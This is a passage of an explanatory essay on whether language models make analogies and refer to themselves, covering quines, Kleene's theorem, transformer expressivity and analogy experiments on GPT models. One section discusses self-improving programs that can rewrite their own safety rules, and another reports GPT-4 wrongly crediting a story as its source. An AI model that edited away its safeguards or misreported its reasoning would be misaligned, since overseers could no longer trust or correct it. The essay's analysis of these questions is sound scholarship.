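The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Marshall's 2002 paper illustrates Metacat with individual runs and does not compare how often Metacat and Copycat find *wyz*. Even a large difference would be hard to attribute to self-monitoring alone, because Marshall also gave Metacat a better way of describing how strings change and a long-term memory for answers.

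Still, something that is only useful on small problems can become indispensable on large ones. Suppose a problem had six obstacles in a row like the missing successor, and failing at any of them sent the program back to the start. With a one-in-ten chance of passing each, it would get through about once in a million tries. A computer can easily make thirty failed attempts at a letter puzzle, but finding a long proof this way would take too many attempts.

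Marshall cites supporting research on students who learned physics from worked examples. The students who learned most also judged their own understanding more accurately. This is a correlation, and the stronger students may simply have been better at both.

Metacat also shows that the two abilities together are not enough for general intelligence. It makes analogies, monitors its own progress, and has a form of second-order computation, because its log represents its own earlier steps as steps, but it can only solve letter puzzles. If language models lack self-monitoring, adding it might help them a great deal, but Metacat gives no reason to think it is the only thing they lack.

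### Prediction and compression

Aaronson offers a rival account in which neither analogy nor self-reference is a separate ingredient of intelligence. He writes that the old ideas that proved right were that intelligence is about prediction and that prediction is about compression.

The link between prediction and compression is exact. If a predictor gives probability *p* to the symbol that actually comes next, a suitable code can store that symbol in about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. A symbol with a probability of one half costs one bit, and a symbol with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs ten. The cost of a whole text is the sum over its symbols:

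*L* = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

Pre-training adjusts a language model's weights to make this sum smaller, so a model that gets better at predicting text also gets better at compressing it. The limit of this compression is the text's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity because one line of code can print them. No method can compute the complexity of every text. A learner can only keep finding shorter descriptions, each of which gives an upper bound on it.

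Pressure to compress could lead a learner to find analogies. A learner that describes the bakery queue and the circling aircraft separately stores the same pattern twice. It can save space by finding their common structure, storing it once and filling in the details of each.

Compression explains analogy-making better than it explains self-reference. People write a great deal about their own thoughts and mistakes, and a model that predicts such writing will learn to talk about thoughts and mistakes. However, knowing how other people go wrong is different from detecting one's own errors. A model of itself would help a network predict text mainly when the network had written some of that text, and nearly all pre-training text comes from someone else. A system trained only to predict might well end up with the imbalance that the Hacker News reader suspects. Reinforcement learning could correct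 it, since a model that catches its own mistakes gets more answers right and earns more reward. The ability would then come partly from the rewards, not from prediction alone.

In its general form, the compression account of intelligence can't be tested, because it can explain any success as good compression and any failure as poor compression. More specific versions can be tested. Researchers could compare models trained only to predict text, and check whether those that predict it better are also better at analogies and at catching their own mistakes. If they were better at analogies but not at catching mistakes, learning to predict text would not be enough to produce both abilities. The success of today's best models can't settle this, because they have also had further training.

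### How Hofstadter's opinion changed

Hofstadter had been wrong about machines before. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess.

Language models troubled him far more. In 2023 a *New York Times* columnist quoted him as saying that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of me". In an interview that year he said he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction. (Computability theory addresses whether such a network can still contain a loop.) He added that the human mind now seemed less mysterious and complex to him than it had when he wrote his books, and that he thought every day about the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people, which depressed him.

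His surprise indicates that he had expected thinking, not just consciousness, to need some kind of loop. If he had thought that loops mattered only for consciousness, a one-directional network that thinks well would not have puzzled him. His surprise therefore supports the common reading of his work more than his other statements do, although a loop in a network's wiring is not in itself self-reference.

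When Horgan asked Hofstadter in June 2025 whether he was still scared, he said yes, and that his fear extended to all of today's AI. He compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and presses harder on the accelerator. In about 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether our machine successors would count as "us". He later changed the year to 2093 and now wondered whether to make it 2033. He still explained the "I" as a strange loop, but Horgan did not ask him whether a language model could have one.

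## What computability theory says about self-reference

Hofstadter expected thinking to need some kind of loop, and Aaronson replies that nobody had to build one. Computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can and cannot do, helps judge between them because it shows how little a machine needs to refer to itself.

### A program that prints its own text

A quine, a program that prints its own text, cannot consist of a print command followed by the program's whole text in quotation marks. A finite text cannot contain a full copy of itself plus anything else. The quotation would have to include the print command and the quotation itself, which would include both again, and so on without end.

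The solution is to use one piece of text twice. It works even in English:

> Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who obeys the first sentence ends up writing both, exactly as they stand. A quine in the programming language Python works the same way:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
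print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name `s`. In the template, `%r` marks where to insert a quoted text, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign. The second line inserts the template into itself and prints the result, which is the same two-line program. Python interprets the marks in the template but only copies the inserted text, so there is no endless regress.

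John von Neumann used the same division in the late 1940s to design a machine that builds copies of itself. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, one module reads a blueprint and builds what it describes. A second module copies the blueprint without interpreting it, and a third runs the other two in order and attaches the copy to the new machine.

A program that can rebuild its own text can do more than print it. This one counts its own characters and prints 63:

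```
s = 's = %r\nt = s %% s\nprint(len(t))'
t = s % s
print(len(t))
```

### Kleene's recursion theorem

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that this trick works for any computable purpose. Write φ<sub>*e*</sub> for the function that program *e* computes. Let *f* be any computable transformation that turns every program text into a program text. Then there is a program *e* such that

φ<sub>*e*</sub> ≃ φ<sub>*f*(*e*)</sub>

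The sign ≃ means that the two programs behave alike on every input: they give the same answer, or both run for ever. In words, however we choose to transform programs, some program behaves the same as its transformed version. (This form of the theorem is due to Hartley Rogers, and Kleene's version follows easily from it.)

For example, let *f* turn any program *x* into a program that prints *x*. By the theorem, there is a program *e* that behaves like *f*(*e*), so *e* prints itself and is a quine. If *f* instead turns *x* into a program that prints the length of *x*, then *e* prints its own length, like the program that printed 63.

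The proof takes three steps:

1. For any program *u*, let *d*(*u*) be the program that does the following with an input: run *u* on *u*'s own text, treat the output as a new program, and run the new program on the input. Writing down *d*(*u*) takes only copying and pasting, so it always succeeds, even if *u* itself would run for ever.
2. Let *v* be the program that takes any text *u* and outputs *f*(*d*(*u*)).
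3. Let *e* be *d*(*v*). By the definition of *d*, this program runs *v* on *v*'s own text, gets *f*(*d*(*v*)), and runs that. But *d*(*v*) is *e*, so *e* runs *f*(*e*).

As in the quine, one text does two jobs, because *v* is both the program that runs and the data it runs on.

The program that the theorem provides may be useless. For example, let *f* turn each program into one that runs it and adds one to its answer. No number equals itself plus one, so the only programs that behave the same after this change are those that never return an answer. Kleene also proved only that some program with access to its own text exists, which does not show that a particular existing program, such as a payroll program, has that access.

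### Self-reference as a by-product

Kleene's proof relies only on the ability to copy text and run a program supplied as data. A machine that can run any such program is called universal, and every ordinary computer is universal except that its memory is limited.

Aaronson argues that someone writing down the axioms of set theory, or building an electronic computer, doesn't need to think about self-reference, only to make sure that the instruction set is universal. Set theory can then prove theorems about itself, and computers can run programs on their own code. He calls this "a free byproduct of universality". People did need to think about self-reference for its most famous uses in logic, which were proofs that something is impossible, such as a method that can always tell whether a program will halt.

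The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose drew a different lesson from the same logic in *The Emperor's New Mind*. Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct, for any suitable formal system that includes arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "this system does not prove this sentence". A consistent system, meaning one that never proves a contradiction, can't prove its sentence, so the sentence is true. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that the sentence is true even though the system can't prove it, so no program can capture human understanding.

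Aaronson thinks Penrose was wrong and reports that most experts agree. The standard reply is that Gödel's proof shows only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the system can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a mathematician must also know that the system is consistent. If the system were a complete description of her own reasoning, she would have no sure way to know it was consistent, and people sometimes believe contradictory things.

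### One pass has a fixed depth

Aaronson's argument requires a universal machine, and a transformer that answers in a single pass is not one. It has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel. A ten-thousand-word question therefore takes more computation than a ten-word one, but it gives the model no more steps in which to build one result on another.

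*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the consequences. Each layer can be translated into a small circuit of logic gates, and these circuits can be stacked to represent the whole pass. If the model stores its numbers with realistic precision, the pass can solve only problems in the class TC<sup>0</sup>. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a reasonable number of gates, including gates that output the majority value of their inputs.

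Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups a thousand times. The natural way to find the ball is to follow the swaps in order. Most complexity theorists believe that no family of fixed-depth circuits of reasonable size can find the ball for every number of swaps, but this was still a conjecture when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote. It was even open whether TC<sup>0</sup> contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). The conjectured limit concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a large model may well manage a short series of swaps in one pass.

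### What feeding the output back adds

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much reading back its own output helps a transformer, depending on how many tokens it writes before it answers. In the table, *n* is the input length, and the last row comes from work that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a suitable transformer can do |
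|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more |
| About *n* | Follow the ball, or simulate any other machine with a fixed number of states |
| About *n*<sup>2</sup> | Tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can do |

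For an input of 1,000 tokens, the second row means writing roughly ten tokens, the third a thousand and the fourth a million. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes the same gain in terms of layers: chain of thought lets a model with few layers solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problems get larger.

The proofs have the transformer simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work from its own earlier output, where each token records what the machine wrote in one step and which way it moved. To determine the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote.

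These results concern what a transformer could do with the right weights, but training may never produce those weights. In Petty and colleagues' grammar test, the reasoning models wrote less as the problems grew, even though they were free to write more.

### Universal, even before training

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, proved that an actual model, Meta's Llama 4, is computationally universal. They used a Lag system, a kind of computer that consists of a string of symbols and a table of rules. At each step it reads the first symbols of the string, adds one or two symbols to the end following the table, and deletes the first symbol. Their Lag system has 1,857 rules and can simulate any computer. An automated search found a prompt with which Llama 4 applied every rule correctly. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024),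 in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had proved the same of Gemini 1.5 Pro, using a Lag system with 2,027 rules.

Lewandowski and colleagues then tried untrained networks with random weights. They trained a separate pair of small networks to translate the Lag system's symbols into inputs for the random network and its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, the random networks also applied all 1,857 rules. The researchers conclude that training makes a model easier to program, because people can give it instructions in ordinary language, but doesn't make it more powerful as a computer.

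They also conclude that the failures other researchers report can't be due to inherent computational limits, since some prompt would produce the right behaviour. This is correct in principle, with unlimited memory. But the prompt might have to contain a complete program for the task, in which case whoever wrote it had already worked out how to do the task. A person with pencil and paper could run the same Lag system from a printed table of its rules, but that wouldn't show that the table can reason.

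So premise 4, that language models lack self-reference, is false if it means that they can't carry out a self-referential computation. By Kleene's theorem, some prompt would make Llama 4 run a program that obtains its own text. But that text would be the program in the prompt. A model could run a quine perfectly without obtaining any information about its weights or what is happening in its layers, just as a laptop that runs the quine above prints two lines of Python that contain no information about its processor.

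Universality also doesn't show whether a model would use such information well. The random networks are universal, but they can't notice a mistake or predict their own answers. If trained models can do these things, they learned to in training, and only experiments can show how well they do them.

Aaronson's comparison between computers and language models is weaker here than it looks, because any universal computer can run programs on their own code, but a model has to learn to talk about itself from its training text. That text doesn't describe the mistake the model is about to make.

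### Strange loop or dynamical feedback?

Some readers of Aaronson's post were surprised that he dismissed a language model's use of its own output, which already seemed like a strange loop to them.

This has some merit. A transformer's layers are levels of a kind, and each chosen word goes from the last layer back to the first, though nothing else does.

Aaronson objects that feedback of this kind is everywhere. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, each state of the grid determines the next. If feedback were enough, three cells blinking on and off would be a strange loop. One reader accepted that consequence, arguing that the Game of Life is universal and that a definition of self-reference should not exclude a universal system. But a system that can contain a self-referential pattern doesn't always contain one, and three blinking cells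 don't describe anything.

Aaronson is right that feedback alone is not self-reference, but "just dynamical feedback" understates its importance, because his own argument depends on it. Any universal system is capable of self-reference, and although a single pass is not universal, feedback makes the whole system universal. Feedback also answers Hofstadter's puzzle about how a one-directional network can think, since the whole system runs in a loop even though signals travel one way within each pass.

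Some models feed back their internal states instead of words, which widens the channel but does not change this verdict. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that such models can match any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of rounds, and can do strictly more when the number of rounds grows only as log *n*. That makes them more powerful computers, but whether they represent themselves still depends on what they feed back.

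### Does self-improvement need a self-model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a system does need a demanding form of self-reference to keep improving itself without outside help. They take the idea from von Neumann, who wondered why machines make things simpler than themselves while living things evolve into more complex ones. He suspected that machines below a critical size would build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for AI, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own operation. They call this ability introspection, although a program could simulate itself without reporting anything about its states.

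If *f* turns any program *x* into one that simulates *x* for at most *T* steps, then by Kleene's theorem some program simulates its own code for at most *T* steps. The limit keeps the simulation from running forever. Zhang and colleagues add to this program a part that scores the simulated run and a part that edits the code, so the resulting program tests itself and writes its own successor.

They prove that a program of this type can eventually turn itself into any other program and can rewrite every part of its own code, so no safety rule written into the code is permanently secure. But the proof uses a scorer that accepts every change and an editor that tries all possible texts in order of length. To reach a particular text of 100 binary digits, the editor would first go through more than 10<sup>30</sup> shorter ones. The theorem concerns which programs can be reached, and the changes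 that lead to them need not be improvements.

Another theorem goes in the opposite direction. If a finite system can make any change to its own code, with no outside supply of that code, it must contain a coded description of itself and a part that can read the description. The proof uses the case where the system changes nothing. It must then output its whole code, so it must be able to reproduce that code. This assumes that a system changes itself by writing out a complete new version. A program that edits part of its code in place doesn't have to reproduce the rest. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that can look up their own code, such as an agent with access to the file that holds its weights.

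A third theorem limits self-improving programs because it shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible successor, whether that successor would meet a given standard of performance. A program can still test a successor for a limited time, as engineers do with any software.

Zhang and colleagues call the threshold a conjecture, and none of this proves it. Even if the conjecture is true, crossing the threshold would not guarantee that a system gets better. Their claim that current language models have not been shown to cross it is a separate judgement about architecture, which they acknowledge doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They give three reasons for the claim: models have not been shown to have access to their weights, a single pass has limited depth, and a model's statements about itself may just repeat phrases from its training text.

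The second reason is weaker than the other two, because chain of thought removes the limit on depth. Zhang and colleagues answer that chain of thought works on text and not on the weights. But if a universal system had its weights as data, it could simulate itself in text, given enough time and memory. This would take impractically long. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token, so if it wrote one token per operation, it would write 200 billion tokens to predict one token of its own output. An agent that could start a second copy of its model could find out what it would do much more easily. The theorem excludes such help, but a company trying to build a self-improving system has no reason to exclude it.

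The threshold is also a poor explanation for the reasoning failures that prompted the Hacker News argument. No one can simulate their own brain neuron by neuron, yet people learn from their mistakes and answer the question about Alice's brother. Since people do these things without a complete description of themselves, the lack of one can't explain why models fail at them.

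## Experiments on analogy-making

Premise 3 of the Hacker News argument, that language models can make analogies, is about what models do when given a problem directly. Llama 4 is computationally universal, so some prompt would make it run Copycat, Hofstadter and Mitchell's letter-string analogy program, but that would be little evidence of its own skill at analogy. Psychologists have given people analogy problems for decades, so researchers could compare the models' scores with people's.

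Analogy-making involves at least three skills. One is completing an analogy that someone else has set up, as in Copycat's puzzles. Another is finding a useful analogy unprompted, as an airport manager might think of a bakery queue. The third is rejecting a promising but misleading comparison. Most experiments on language models test only completion.

### GPT-3 against students

The main dispute began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which tested 57 students and a version of GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's best models, on letter-string puzzles. The puzzles used six kinds of change, such as replacing the last letter with its successor, removing a repeated letter or sorting the string. The harder puzzles added further differences between the example and the new string, which the paper calls generalisations. For instance, if *abcd* becomes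 *abce*, then *iijjkkll* should become *iijjkkmm*, because each pair of letters is treated as a single letter.

GPT-3 beat the average student, with odds of answering correctly that were 1.76 times as high, and it tended to struggle with the same kinds of puzzle (a correlation of 0.7). It also beat the average of 40 students on "digit matrices", which are three-by-three grids of numbers with one missing. A simple one has the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, so the answer is 6. The researchers had invented this test, so GPT-3 could not have seen it in training. They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy, though nobody had trained it to.

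### A reordered alphabet

Letter strings are different because the web contains the alphabet in its usual order countless times. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore tested GPT-3 with a shuffled alphabet. Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reasoning or Reciting?* that a model in such tests should do about as well under unfamiliar conditions as under familiar ones if it has learned a general procedure, but worse if it relies on habits tied to the usual conditions.

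Here is one of the shuffled alphabets, with a problem that uses it:

```
xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

If qahv becomes qahm, what does kwbf become?
```

1. The first three letters of *qahv* stay the same, and only the *v* changes, to *m*.
2. In this alphabet, *v* is followed by *g* and then *m*, so the last letter has moved two places along.
3. The last letter of *kwbf* is *f*, which is followed by *z* and then *t*. The answer is *kwbt*.

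Two wrong answers are tempting. *Kwbm* copies the letter *m* instead of the relation, and *kwbh* moves two places along the ordinary alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger study with about 260 people and three GPT models. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On puzzles without generalisations, people did about as well with an altered alphabet as with the usual one, while the models' accuracy fell sharply, especially with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. The hardest puzzles, which had three generalisations, are less informative because people and models both did badly on them. People solved 26% and GPT-4 solved 20%.

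With the ordinary alphabet, GPT-3 scored about the same as it had for Webb and colleagues, but Lewis and Mitchell's volunteers did better on the simple puzzles than the students in the earlier study. Whether GPT-3 reached "human level" therefore depended partly on which group of people it was compared with.

In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson and colleagues (2024) gave simple letter-string analogies to adults, children aged seven to nine and four models, using the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. According to Lewis and Mitchell, the models did poorly compared with people on the unfamiliar versions in this study too.

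When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in the digit matrices from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could identify the blank's position, so it had not misread the grid. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its score, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the drop. A possible explanation is that a model trained to predict the next token does best when the missing piece comes last.

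### Was the problem counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the shuffled alphabet also tests counting, which models of the time did badly. They argued that solving the problem above requires working out that *v* is the 16th letter and *m* the 18th. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it wrote code to look up the letters' positions, and it did about as well as people and better than GPT-4 without code.

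GPT-4 with code matched people because they also found the problems hard, not because it reliably solved them. Going by the paper's count of errors, it got 40 of 60 right when letters moved one place and 30 of 60 when they moved two.

Some of the errors were also reasonable answers. In one puzzle, *xklyw* becomes *xylkw*, and the solver has to change *hrqaj* in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters by the shuffled alphabet, which gives *jrqah*. But swapping the second and fourth letters fits the example just as well and gives *haqrj*. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed an alternative rule that fitted the example, and the share was similar for people.

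The best evidence for the counting explanation comes from ten problems in which GPT-4 had to extend a string with the letter two places along. It got nine wrong because it used a step of one place and didn't run code to check. On the tenth, it ran the code and answered correctly.

However, some of GPT-4's improvement with code may have come from step-by-step reasoning rather than the ability to count. The researchers told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually also reasoned step by step.

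Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting explanation. They argued that a solver only needs to know what "next" and "previous" mean in the given alphabet, not that *b* is its sixth letter. They had tested this separately, and GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. This is a good reply for problems where letters move one place, but less so for those where they move two. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4 often failed to use a step in an analogy when it could take that step on its own.

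### What is known about newer models

These results come from older models, dating from 2022 to 2024, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately did not test reasoning models. Donvito and Lieto wrote in 2026 that no published study had systematically assessed systems as recent as GPT-5.2 on tasks involving analogy and metaphor.

The closest results for reasoning models come from a text version of the grid puzzles used in intelligence tests. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 88% of 100 such problems and o3-mini solved 87%. On a harder set with a much larger range of numbers, they solved 86% and 81%. Their accuracy on arithmetic rules fell further, from about 80% to 68% for o1 and 61% for o3-mini, so they seem to have had more trouble with calculation than with seeing the pattern.

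Small models can still struggle with the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two of them could usually replace a last letter with its successor after seeing two examples, but had more trouble replacing a first letter with its predecessor. On the predecessor task, one model from Google's Gemma family always copied the unchanged last letter correctly but got the first letter right only 24% of the time.

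Difficulty with counting is now a weak explanation for larger models' failures. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80% of the time without reasoning and 99% of the time with it. If counting was the obstacle, models like these should do well on reordered alphabets when they reason first. Systems that prove open conjectures would probably solve *kwbf* too, but this prediction needs testing.

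### Matching words with symbols

Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, avoided alphabetical order altogether. They gave 194 people, mostly students, and several models puzzles such as this one:

```
square    => C C C
rectangle => c c c
circle    => C C
oval      => ?
```

The answer is *c c*, because an oval is to a circle as a rectangle is to a square. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 405B did not do significantly worse than people on these puzzles. GPT-3 got about half right, which led Musker and colleagues to suggest that earlier claims of human-level analogy had been premature.

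Another set of puzzles depended on what the words mean. If a horse is `* * * *`, an ant is `! ! ! ! ! !` and a chicken is `! !`, then a human is `* *`, because the number of symbols gives the number of legs and asterisks mark mammals. Claude 3 did about as well as people on every version. GPT-4 matched or beat people when only categories mattered, but got 20–30% right when it had to produce the right number of symbols. It also had trouble with numbers of symbols in a check that needed no analogy, which supports Webb and colleagues' point that poor counting can be mistaken for poor analogy-making.

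But counting can't explain the other differences. Shuffling the lines of a puzzle lowered all three models' scores but not people's. The researchers also replaced the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace", so that only the symbols carried a pattern. People's scores fell by about 15 percentage points, Claude 3's by about 50 and GPT-4's by about 60. Claude 3 and GPT-4 got 80–90% right when the researchers removed the words completely, so they could complete the pattern but did not ignore the irrelevant words.

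People can also be misled this way. Their accuracy was about 50 points lower when only the last word was unrelated ("lime" instead of "oval") than when there were no words. Presumably they had inferred from the three sensible lines that the words mattered.

### Stories with the same events and different causes

Story problems separate surface resemblance from deeper structure. In one of 18 by Gentner and her colleagues, a mule called Julius sees some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to find out, but is disappointed because he can't reach them. The solver chooses between two stories about Cindy, who sees some records in a shop. In one, she suspects they are bad, wants to buy them to check, and is disappointed that she can't afford them. In the other, she wants the records, can't afford them, and decides they are probably boring anyway.

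Both stories have Cindy, records and disappointment, so these details don't show which is the better analogy. The first story is better because Cindy's low opinion of the records comes first and makes her curious, as with Julius and the pears. In the second, her low opinion comes last and consoles her.

Webb and colleagues found that students clearly beat GPT-3 on these problems, and 15 of the 54 students chose correctly every time. GPT-4 did much better, scoring 86% to people's 78% in Lewis and Mitchell's study. But the order of the choices affected GPT-4, which got all 18 problems right when the correct story came first and 13 when it came second, while people scored 78% either way. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded the correct stories to make them less like the originals sentence by sentence, GPT-4 fell to 72% and people to 70%. With only 18 stories, the difference between those two drops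 could be due to chance.

The wording matters because a solver can often find the correct choice just by measuring how similar the texts are. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that BERT, a small language model from 2018, represented the original story as more similar to the correct choice 78% of the time. People scored 85% in that study, but the problems they found easy were not the ones BERT got right, which suggests that they solved the problems differently.

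Researchers have since built a benchmark with over 1,000 problems of this kind. According to Lewis and Mitchell, people were substantially more accurate on it than any model tested, particularly when the two stories came from very different settings.

### Finding an analogy without a hint

In all these tests, the researchers tell the solver which things to compare. In everyday life, people have to find the comparison themselves, and they struggle to do so. In a 1980 experiment, Gick and Holyoak had people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down different roads. They then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) recounts that 35–43% of people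 solved the problem without a hint in one version of the experiment, while in another everyone solved it once they were told to use the story.

Webb and colleagues tried this informally with GPT-3. It found the solution after reading the general's story, but not when it also read two irrelevant stories. When they told it to consider the earlier stories, it identified the relevant one and solved the problem. People show the same pattern. The test would be hard to repeat with today's models, which have probably learned the answer from their training text.

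Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, used less familiar material. They gave two stories, then one of two problems, to 199 students and to GPT-4 in 60 runs. One story described the doctor's solution. The other was about shipwrecked sailors who believed that dolphins push people to safety. The belief survived because sailors who were pushed the other way never came home to correct it.

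The doctor's story was meant to help with a problem about a coastal factory that could not get all its supplies by road or by rail alone. The dolphin story was meant to help with a problem about a training course that greatly helped the volunteers who finished it but failed when the company made everyone take it.

Without a hint, GPT-4 used the intended idea in 14 of 15 answers about the course but in only 1 of 15 about the factory. Students used it 20% of the time for the course and 6% for the factory. GPT-4 may not have used the dolphin story in its 14 successes, because it could have learned elsewhere that volunteers who finish a course are a biased sample. It never said that it had used a story, and because GPT-4 and the students all read the stories first, there is no baseline without them.

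The researchers then told solvers that they could use one of the stories. GPT-4 now used the intended idea every time, but it also credited the wrong story almost every time:

| After the hint | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory: said they used the right story | 12 of 46 | 15 of 15 |
| Factory: said they used the wrong story | 6 of 46 | 15 of 15 |
| Course: said they used the right story | 18 of 46 | 15 of 15 |
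| Course: said they used the wrong story | 6 of 46 | 14 of 15 |

Puranam and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is good at producing analogies but bad at screening them, and that its mistaken links were mostly based on superficial similarities, such as the sea appearing in both the dolphin story and the factory problem. But GPT-4 solved the problems despite the wrong story. It may have mentioned both stories because it interpreted the hint as a request to do so, and a model's account of how it reached an answer may be inaccurate.

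There is therefore very little evidence on unprompted analogy. It consists of an informal trial with GPT-3 and 30 runs of a 2024 model, and half of those runs used a problem the model could probably solve without the story. Even these tests put the useful story in the same conversation as the problem, whereas a scientist who recalls something she read ten years ago has to find it among everything else she knows. Recent systems have proved open problems, which shows that they can find good ideas without being told where to look, but we can't tell from a finished proof whether the idea came from an analogy.

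### Rejecting a misleading resemblance

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on misleading resemblances. The researchers took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The researchers don't describe this as a test of analogy, but it resembles one because the solver has to notice that a familiar case no longer applies.

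Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 85% on the real riddles and 51% on the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop. Nearly all of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, scoring 81% compared with 51% on the real ones.

Memorisation explains at least part of this. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models were more likely to solve riddles they could recite, but less likely to solve altered versions of them. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because none of them used extended reasoning, while people had no time limit. A model that reasoned before answering might well account for the fact that Monday comes after Sunday.

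Fascendini and colleagues link people's flexibility to monitoring their own thinking and adjusting it to the task. Lewis and Mitchell similarly suggest that people cope with strange alphabets because they can deliberate about their own thinking, which they say AI systems largely can't. If so, some apparent failures of analogy are failures of self-monitoring, which would fit the Hacker News argument. But neither study measured self-monitoring, so this explanation is still a guess, whereas there is direct evidence for memorisation as a cause, at least for the riddles.

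### Similar scores, different methods

A correct answer doesn't show how a model produced it. Musker and colleagues add that mistakes are equally hard to interpret. Researchers often dismiss a model's success as a shallow trick but treat its failure as proof that it lacks the ability, though they would make allowances for a person who failed because of confusing instructions. GPT-4's trouble with numbers of symbols shows why they should make the same allowances for models.

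Comparing errors helps show whether two solvers use the same method, since they should then find the same problems hard. GPT-3 and the students had similar difficulties with letter strings, which is some evidence that they used a similar method, but those problems may be hard for any method. A model with more human-like scores also doesn't necessarily make more human-like errors. Musker and colleagues found that Claude 3's scores were closer to people's than GPT-4's were, but GPT-4 made more human-like kinds of errors.

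How much this matters depends on the question. Donvito and Lieto repeat the old comparison with an aeroplane, which flies without working like a bird. To explain human analogy-making, a psychologist needs a model that makes analogies the way people do. Premise 3 requires only that language models can make analogies by some method. The best models of 2024 already met that standard for completing analogies on many tests.

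The method a model uses still matters for predicting its failures, because a model that relies on similar wording will fail when the wording changes, while one that represents the relations should not. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) suggests checking whether a model's internal representations contain the relations an analogy depends on. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) is one of several studies that look for these relations inside models.

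## Experiments on what models know about themselves

Premise 4 of the Hacker News argument is that language models lack self-reference. Researchers can test parts of this claim by asking models about themselves and comparing the answers with what the models do. Finding out how a model arrived at a correct answer is harder, because a model trained on a lot of text about language models can answer many questions about itself without using any information about its own workings.

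### Sentences that refer to themselves

One early test was about sentences rather than models. Thrush, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *I am a Strange Dataset*, wrote 200 puzzles like this one:

> The penultimate word in this sentence is …

The solver has to judge the sentence as it will be once complete, so the right ending is "is", which looks odd but makes the sentence true. "Sentence" is tempting because it is the second-to-last word so far, but adding it moves "is" into that position and makes the finished sentence false.

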